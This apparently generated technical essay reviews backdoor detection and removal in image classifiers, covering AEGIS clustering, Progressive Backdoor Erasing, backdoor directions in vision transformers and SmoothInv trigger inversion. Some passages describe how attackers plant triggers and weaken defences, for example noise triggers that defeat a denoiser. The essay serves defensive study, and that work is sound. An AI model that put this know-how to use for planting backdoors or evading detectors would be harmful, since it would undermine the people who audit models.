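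They attribute this to the task being too easy. With only two classes, a model can often tell them apart by the background without learning much about what a horse looks like. They recommend training on richer datasets, where such shortcuts are not enough.

If all the zebras acquire blue sky, the translated images form one group, and AEGIS would pass the class. Extra clusters can appear only when something besides the pattern also leads to the label, as when a feeder and the bird itself both lead to "hummingbird". The images are therefore worth looking at even when the number of clusters is normal.

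### Testing a suspicious cluster

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the structure of the training data, no test can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. If a shop stamps a small square on some of its sneaker photographs as a logo, the dataset is identical to one in which an attacker stamped the same square on the same photographs, and so the classifiers trained on the two datasets are identical too. Khaddaj and colleagues also assume that a backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, which gives them a detection method with guarantees. The method would not help with a natural feature that is stronger.

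Natural features can be strong enough to cause confusion. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports natural counterparts for most types of planted backdoor in models trained on clean data. *EX-RAY* (2021) gives an example in which the trigger reconstructed for the target class "junco", a small bird, shows the bird's eyes and beak. It describes telling such triggers from planted ones as an open problem.

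A user of AEGIS can still learn a lot by first checking what the images in the cluster have in common. If they show an ostrich, the classifier is right to call them birds, and the cluster needs no further explanation. If they share something that is not part of the object, such as a square, a watermark or a feeder, the user needs to find out whether that pattern alone can change a prediction.

Neuhaus and colleagues tested this with real photographs from the web that showed a spurious feature but not the object. Four ImageNet models still assigned them to the object's class. Pictures of a feeder with bees on it were classified as "hummingbird", although bees have a class of their own. Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it can lead a model to predict the class without the object. Real photographs avoid the artefacts of pasting, but they are hard to find for an arbitrary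 square, so a user would have to add the pattern to clean images of other classes.

That version of the test needs a control, because covering part of a picture can change its label whatever the patch looks like. The user could put the suspected square on 100 handbags, then repeat the test with a different square of the same size in the same place, and compare how many handbags are labeled as sneakers. If 90 are with the suspected square and 2 with the other, the pattern is causing the change. If the numbers are similar, the cluster probably has another cause, or the copy isn't good enough.

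A positive result shows that the classifier relies on the pattern, but not that somebody planted it. In the outsourcing scenario, the user supplied the original data and can search those clean images for the pattern. An attacker is needed to explain a square that appears in none of the 60,000 images, but not a watermark that already appears on many of the apple photographs. If an attacker used an everyday object such as a fork as the trigger, the user would find forks in the clean data, but no more often in the target class than in other classes.

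The table shows the results to expect for each kind of case.

| Cause of the cluster | What its images share | Effect of the pattern on new images | Where the clean data contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostriches in "Bird" | A real kind of bird | The scenery around an ostrich changes little | In the class |
| 7s with a bar | A bar across the stem | A bar on a 5 rarely makes it a 7 | Mainly in the class |
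| Different rates of pneumonia at two hospitals | Traces of one scanner | Healthy lungs with those traces may become "Pneumonia" | More often in the class than elsewhere |
| Gold clutch bags labelled "Sneaker" | Gold clutch bags | New gold clutch bags become "Sneaker" | In the class, under the wrong label |
| A backdoor with a corner square | The square | Images of almost anything become "Sneaker" | Nowhere |

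Someone who downloaded the model from a public repository may not have its training data and would have to do without the last column. They could still find out that a square makes the model classify handbags as sneakers, which is reason enough not to use it, but they could not tell whether an attacker or a shop's logo caused this.

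## Classifiers trained without adversarial examples

Adversarial training is slow, so a user is more likely to have a standard model than a robust one. Soremekun and colleagues tried AEGIS on two standard CIFAR-10 models, one clean and one with a corner-square backdoor in the "Horse" class. Mean shift found two clusters for every class in both models, so AEGIS correctly judged the first model clean but missed the backdoor in the second.

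One poisoned model is weak evidence, and AEGIS could have missed its backdoor by chance. AEGIS found the same kind of backdoor in a robust CIFAR-10 model in all 14 repetitions with effectively the same settings. But even if it missed 19 percent of the time, it would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding 14 times in a row.

Soremekun and colleagues say they expected the failure because AEGIS relies on a data distribution that is typical of robust models. This explanation is rather vague. An attacker poisons both kinds of model with the same images, so "Horse" is a mixture in both. Standard models also learn the backdoor well, and their last hidden layer can separate the two parts of a class, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment with stamped digits. Translation is therefore the more likely weak point.

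### What translation might do to a standard model

*Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* notes that PGD tends to produce random-looking noise on a standard model. If the same kind of noise gets all 500 seeds classified as "Horse", none of the translated images has to contain the square, and they form a single cluster.

A rough calculation suggests why noise might raise the "Horse" score more efficiently than the square. Attacks within a distance of 0.5 change nearly all of the standard CIFAR-10 model's answers. The square covers less than 1 percent of the picture, so it has at most nine pixels, or 27 values. Adding a white square of that size to a mid-grey corner takes a distance of $0.5\times\sqrt{27}\approx2.6$. If both changes raise the score steadily and by the same amount, noise raises it about five times as much per unit of distance. This probably overstates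 the advantage of noise, because the attacks only had to produce any wrong label, and reaching a chosen class usually takes a larger change.

But translation continues after the label changes. With steps of length 1.5, the gradient in this example would move the image about 1.47 towards the noise and 0.28 towards the square at each step. After ten steps, the image would contain a complete square and a lot of noise. The same would happen to every seed, so the translated images would again form only one cluster.

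Two clusters could therefore appear either because translation never used the trigger or because it added the trigger to every image. An experimenter who knows the trigger could find out which happened by comparing the hidden-layer activations of the translated images with those of images actually stamped with the trigger. Nobody seems to have done this for the AEGIS model, but researchers have made similar comparisons with ordinary adversarial examples.

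### Adversarial examples that behave like triggered images

Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, used untargeted attacks, which raise the loss for the correct label without choosing a new one. A clean CIFAR-10 model assigned the adversarial images about evenly to the wrong classes, which would put roughly 11 percent in each. Models with a backdoor assigned more than 40 percent to the backdoor's target class, whichever class that was.

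They then compared features from the last convolutional layer for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they measured how far the triggered version's features were from those of two adversarial versions, one made for the backdoored model and one for a clean model.

| Backdoor | Distance with the clean model's adversarial images | Distance with the backdoored model's adversarial images | Reduction |
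|---|---|---|---|
| SIG, a pattern of faint stripes | 135.91 | 78.18 | 42% |
| Blend, a second image mixed into the picture | 124.22 | 75.09 | 40% |
| DynamicAtt, a different trigger for each image | 40.42 | 28.66 | 29% |
| WaNet, a slight warping of the picture | 48.13 | 15.85 | 67% |

Mu and colleagues conclude that adversarial and triggered images activate the same neurons. The distances don't quite establish this, because the backdoored model classifies many of its adversarial images as the target class, and images with the same predicted label tend to have similar features anyway. A better control would be the distance from the adversarial images to clean images of the target class, horses. If the adversarial images were closer to deer images stamped with the trigger than to clean horse images, the trigger would be the likely reason.

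Their t-SNE map has the same limitation. Many of the adversarial images lie on a belt close to the triggered images, but the clean images of the target class are also nearby. Mu and colleagues say all three lie on one manifold, a continuous surface in the feature space, whereas AEGIS needs separate groups.

They also prove a result for linear classifiers. Suppose the trigger is a pattern $P$ that the attacker adds to $\ell$ training images, and $r$ is the adversarial change. If the clean images are separable with a large enough margin $\tau$, the part of $r$ that points along $P$, written $r_\perp$, satisfies

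$$\frac{|r_\perp|}{|r|}\;\ge\;\frac{c\,\ell|P|^2}{\sqrt{c^2\ell^2|P|^4+\left(\ell|P|^2+\dfrac{\sqrt2\,K}{e^{\tau}+K}\right)^2}},\qquad c=\sqrt2-1,$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. They take this to mean that the adversarial change is very similar to the trigger. But however many images the attacker poisons, the right-hand side stays below $c/\sqrt{c^2+1}\approx0.38$. The theorem therefore allows an angle of up to about 67 degrees between the change and the trigger.

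That is still far from chance, since a random direction among the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image would typically have only about 2 percent of its length along the trigger. So the theorem supports the claim that adversarial changes carry information about the backdoor, but it doesn't show that they reproduce the trigger. It also gives no reason to expect separate clusters, because the bound applies to the adversarial change for any image.

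### Using adversarial examples to remove a backdoor

Progressive Backdoor Erasing uses this connection for repair. When clean images are available, it has two steps:

1. Make adversarial versions of the clean images and fine-tune the model on them with their correct labels.
2. Fine-tune the model again on the unaltered images to restore its accuracy.

If the adversarial images contain the trigger's features, training pairs those features with every label instead of only the target label, which weakens their association with the target label. When no clean set is available, the method first repairs the model using random images from the poisoned training data. It then keeps the images whose class scores changed least between the original and repaired models, and repeats the repair with that cleaner set.

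Using clean images equal to about 5 percent of the training data, the erasing method reduced the success rate of a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 from 100 to 1.09 percent, while accuracy fell only from 94.67 to 94.20 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same images reduced the success rate to 6.53 percent but lowered accuracy much more. The difference in success rate was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, where the patch trigger worked 99.26 percent of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.65 percent of the time after the erasing method.

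These results make it unlikely that adversarial images on standard models are just noise unrelated to the backdoor. But fine-tuning on adversarial images could also weaken a backdoor by changing the model's features more widely than ordinary fine-tuning does. A useful control would be to fine-tune the backdoored model on adversarial images made for a different, clean model. If those images removed the backdoor equally well, the trigger's features could not explain the removal.

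In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) extend the method to make the model resistant to adversarial examples as well. As the backdoor disappears, fine-tuning on adversarial images gradually becomes ordinary adversarial training. They report that on the full ImageNet dataset, the most common label for adversarial images was still the backdoor's target class.

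This suggests that a different detector for standard models could attack clean images without choosing a target class, then check whether an unusual number end up in the same class. AEGIS cannot use this signal because it pushes every seed towards the class under examination.

### The backdoor direction in vision transformers

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether adversarial changes use the trigger's features. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. An extra class token collects information from the whole image, and the model bases its prediction on that token. The study used standard transformers with 12 blocks of layers.

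With the trigger known, the researchers took pairs of clean images $x$ and triggered images $x_t$ and averaged the differences between their activations at layer $l$:

$$r^l=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,x_t)}\left(x_t^l-x^l\right).$$

They call $r^l$ the backdoor direction. To check that the model depends on it, they chose one representative direction $\hat r$ of length 1 for each model and removed it from the weights that write to the tokens:

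$$W_{\text{new}}=W-\hat r\hat r^{T}W.$$

Across 33 models, this reduced the backdoor's average success rate from 97.7 to 6.7 percent, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8 to 82.0 percent. The direction therefore has a causal role, which cannot be inferred from a distance between feature vectors.

They then ran five steps of PGD from 3,200 clean test images, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 8/255, or about 3 percent of its range. For each image, they computed the cosine similarity between the resulting change in the class token and the backdoor direction. The similarity is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The table shows results for CIFAR-100 with 10 percent of the training images poisoned. In the last two columns, the first number is the average for images that were classified as the target class after PGD, and the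 second is the average for the rest.

| Backdoor | Landed in the target class | Similarity at layer 7 | Similarity at layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPP, fewer colour levels | 41.5% | 0.84 / 0.21 | 0.87 / 0.12 |
| BadNet, a visible patch | 7.6% | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.29 / −0.02 |
| WaNet, a slight warping | 4.0% | 0.72 / −0.18 | 0.73 / −0.06 |
| TrojanNN, a patch derived from a model | 0.7% | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.38 / 0.00 |
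| Blended, a second image mixed in | 0.2% | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.23 / 0.00 |

If the adversarial images were spread evenly over the 100 classes, each class would receive about 1 percent of them. The target class clearly received more than its share in the BPP model. It also did in the BadNet and WaNet models, but to a lesser extent, and some other classes received similar numbers. For two other attacks, the target class received almost no images, with two out of 3,200 for one attack and none for the other.

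On CIFAR-10, at the same level of poisoning, between 16 and 38 percent of the images landed in the target class, which is more than an even split across classes would give but less than the 40 percent that Mu and colleagues report. On Tiny-ImageNet, the figure for SSBA, another faint trigger, rose from 3.8 to 69.5 percent when the share of poisoned training images went from 5 to 10 percent. Landing in the target class is evidently not a reliable sign of a backdoor in these transformers.

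Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the effect is largely confined to datasets with few classes. Niu and colleagues' result on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, doesn't fit this conclusion well. One possible reason is that the earlier work used convolutional networks. Another is that Mu and colleagues chose different perturbation settings for each backdoor, which could have made the effect look more general.

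The similarities at layer 7 are more informative than the landing rates. For BPP and WaNet, the images that reached the target class had moved strongly along the backdoor direction, and most of the others had not. For BadNet, the two groups did not differ. The BadNet similarity rose only near the end of the network, and Karayalçin and colleagues attribute most of that rise to the images being predicted as the target class. Mu and colleagues' feature distances have the same problem, because near the output any two changes that lead to the same label will look somewhat alike.

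The BadNet result shows that small perturbations can reach a class without the patch, but it doesn't show what longer translations do. PGD could change each pixel value by only 3 percent, which is too little to draw a bright patch. AEGIS's translation has no effective limit on the change, so it might still add the square after the label has changed. The result therefore doesn't settle whether AEGIS failed because translation reached "Horse" without using the square.

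### Starting from triggered images

Karayalçin and colleagues also ran 15 steps of PGD from images that already had the trigger. They report that 20 to 50 percent of the resulting images returned to their original class, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance on CIFAR-100. For TrojanNN at the highest level of poisoning, their main table gives 47.6 percent, but the corresponding appendix entry lists 156 of 3,200 images, or about 5 percent. The larger figure may count only the images whose label changed.

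In these runs, the changes in the later layers pointed away from the backdoor direction. For BadNet on CIFAR-100 with 10 percent poisoning, their average similarity to that direction at layer 11 was −0.82 for images that returned to their original class and −0.70 for the others. For Blended, it was −0.92 in both groups. PGD thus tends to remove the backdoor feature when it is already active, even for visible triggers, whose feature it rarely activates when starting from a clean image.

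This asymmetry matters for AEGIS because a standard model's gradients contain clear information about a patch trigger once the patch is present, but AEGIS's user has only clean seeds. The problem is similar to the earlier example of a unit that responds only to a bright corner.

Feature-space trigger inversion methods look for the backdoor feature without access to the trigger. According to Karayalçin and colleagues, they generally search for a set of backdoor neurons in the features that the network extracts and ignore the intermediate layers. This suits convolutional networks better than transformers, where a feature may be a direction spread over many neurons. If a direction is spread evenly over 768 activations, the usual width of this transformer, each neuron's component is less than 4 percent of the direction's length.

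Their own detector uses no images. It checks whether the weights in the early layers align unusually well with the output weights of one class. It found WaNet and BPP backdoors easily, had mixed results for SSBA and failed on patch triggers such as TrojanNN. AEGIS showed nearly the opposite pattern and was most reliable on visible squares.

### Smoothing a standard model with noise

*SmoothInv*, the method in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, tries to make the gradients of a standard model useful without retraining it. It replaces the classifier's output $F(x)$ with an average over noisy copies of the image:

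$$G(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}F\big(T(x+\delta_i)\big),\qquad \delta_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

The noise $\delta_i$ is independent for each pixel value and has standard deviation $\sigma$. The function $T$ either denoises each noisy copy before classification or leaves it unchanged. The experiments averaged over 40 copies, though ten were enough in most cases.

Averaging the gradient over noise reduces the influence of small, rapid ripples in the class score. Suppose that, as an image changes in some direction, the score contains two waves. One has height 1 and repeats every 5 units of distance, and the other has height 0.1 and repeats every 0.5 units. Both have a maximum slope of about 1.26, so the small ripple can affect the gradient as much as the large wave. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the height of a wave of length $\lambda$ by $\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2)$.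 With $\sigma=0.25$, the large wave keeps 95 percent of its height and the ripple keeps 0.7 percent, so the averaged gradient comes almost entirely from the large wave.

To reveal a trigger, the method starts from one clean image $x$ and uses PGD to find a change $p$ that makes the smoothed classifier predict class $y$:

$$\min_{\|p\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;-\log G(x+p)_y.$$

The method takes 400 steps, each a twentieth as long as the budget $\varepsilon$. The steps could cover 20 times the budget in total, so the projection has an effect, unlike in AEGIS. The researchers tried budgets of 5 and 10 with four noise levels and kept the most effective result for each starting image.

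The method was tested on four backdoored models. Success was measured by adding the change found for one image to other clean images and counting how many of those the model then classified as the target class. The table gives averages over ten starting images.

| Change added to other images | Polygon | Coloured square | Nine pixels | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's trigger | 100% | 54% | 99.29% | 79.73% |
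| Neural Cleanse, from one image | 12.2% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD without smoothing | 36% | 54% | 84.08% | 84.89% |
| SmoothInv with a denoiser | 72% | 83.2% | 92.05% | 93.9% |
| SmoothInv without a denoiser | 88% | 88.2% | 99.5% | 99.53% |

The comparison with Neural Cleanse is somewhat unfair, because Neural Cleanse normally works from many images. The comparison with unsmoothed PGD is more useful. The models with the nine-pixel and one-pixel triggers have 1,000 classes, yet a change that unsmoothed PGD found for a single image still sent about 84 percent of other images to the target class. Unsmoothed PGD had therefore quite likely found something close to the trigger.

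The budget may explain why this differs from the BadNet result in vision transformers. The nine-pixel trigger moves an image by an average distance of 3.08 and the one-pixel trigger by 1.04, so a budget of 5 leaves room for either. The budget in the PGD runs on the transformers was too small to produce a visible patch. AEGIS's translations are more like the runs with room for the trigger, so many of its "Horse" images plausibly did contain the square. If so, AEGIS missed the backdoor because the trigger was too common among the translated images to form a separate cluster. This evidence is indirect because the models, datasets and step sizes all differed.

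The changes that SmoothInv finds also partly resemble the original triggers. For the nine-pixel and one-pixel backdoors, they appeared in the top left corner, where the attacker had put the trigger, and had a similar contrast between white pixels and their neighbours. For the polygon backdoor, they formed a green patch on the object in the foreground. The recovered patterns are not exact copies, however. The one-pixel trigger worked 79.73 percent of the time, while the pattern recovered for it worked 99.53 percent of the time. The polygon trigger moves an image by an average distance of 47.51, far more than SmoothInv's budget of 10 allows.

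The success rate depended on the starting image. For the nine-pixel backdoor, changes found from plain white and plain black images worked every time, while those found from two photographs with uneven corners worked 82.46 and 75.09 percent of the time.

An attacker who knows about the smoothing can make it less effective. A trigger made of random noise stopped working once the denoiser was applied. Without the denoiser, SmoothInv still found changes that worked 64.84 percent of the time with a budget of 10 and 91.24 percent with a budget of 20. In another test, the attacker trained the model to classify noisy triggered images correctly. The recovered changes still worked 88.81 percent of the time, and the training weakened the attacker's own trigger.

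### Whether clustering smoothed translations would work

One could combine the two methods by translating 500 seeds with the smoothed gradients and clustering the results as AEGIS does. Smoothing would remove much of the noise that makes translated images from standard models hard to interpret. Some seeds might then develop horse features while others develop the square.

The main reason to doubt that this would work is that SmoothInv finds triggers so reliably. For the nine-pixel and one-pixel backdoors, nearly every starting image led to an effective trigger. That is good for reconstructing triggers, but AEGIS counts clusters, so it needs some seeds to lead to the ordinary class. If nearly all of its seeds led to the trigger, there would again be only two clusters, and AEGIS would miss the backdoor.

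The version without a denoiser makes this problem worse. It recovered triggers better than the version with one, although the smoothed classifier was less accurate on clean images. That accuracy hardly matters for finding a trigger, as long as the trigger survives the noise, but it matters a great deal for clustering, because a classifier that can no longer recognise horses in noisy pictures is unlikely to guide a seed towards a horse. The denoiser might help with clustering, even though it made the recovered triggers weaker.

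The amount of computation would also rise. With 500 seeds, 400 steps and 40 noisy copies, each class would need 8 million gradient computations, compared with 10,000 for AEGIS if it uses 20 steps per seed. Using 10 noisy copies would reduce the total to 2 million, still 200 times as many as AEGIS.

SmoothInv identifies the target class without counting clusters. It finds a change for each class and tests whether that change also works on other images. In the four models, only the changes for the true target class transferred well, within a reasonable range of perturbation budgets. This test would catch a backdoor even if every seed led to the trigger. But all four models had backdoors, so the results don't show how often the test would wrongly flag a clean model, and the paper leaves detection to future work. A natural shortcut such as a watermark could transfer in the same way.
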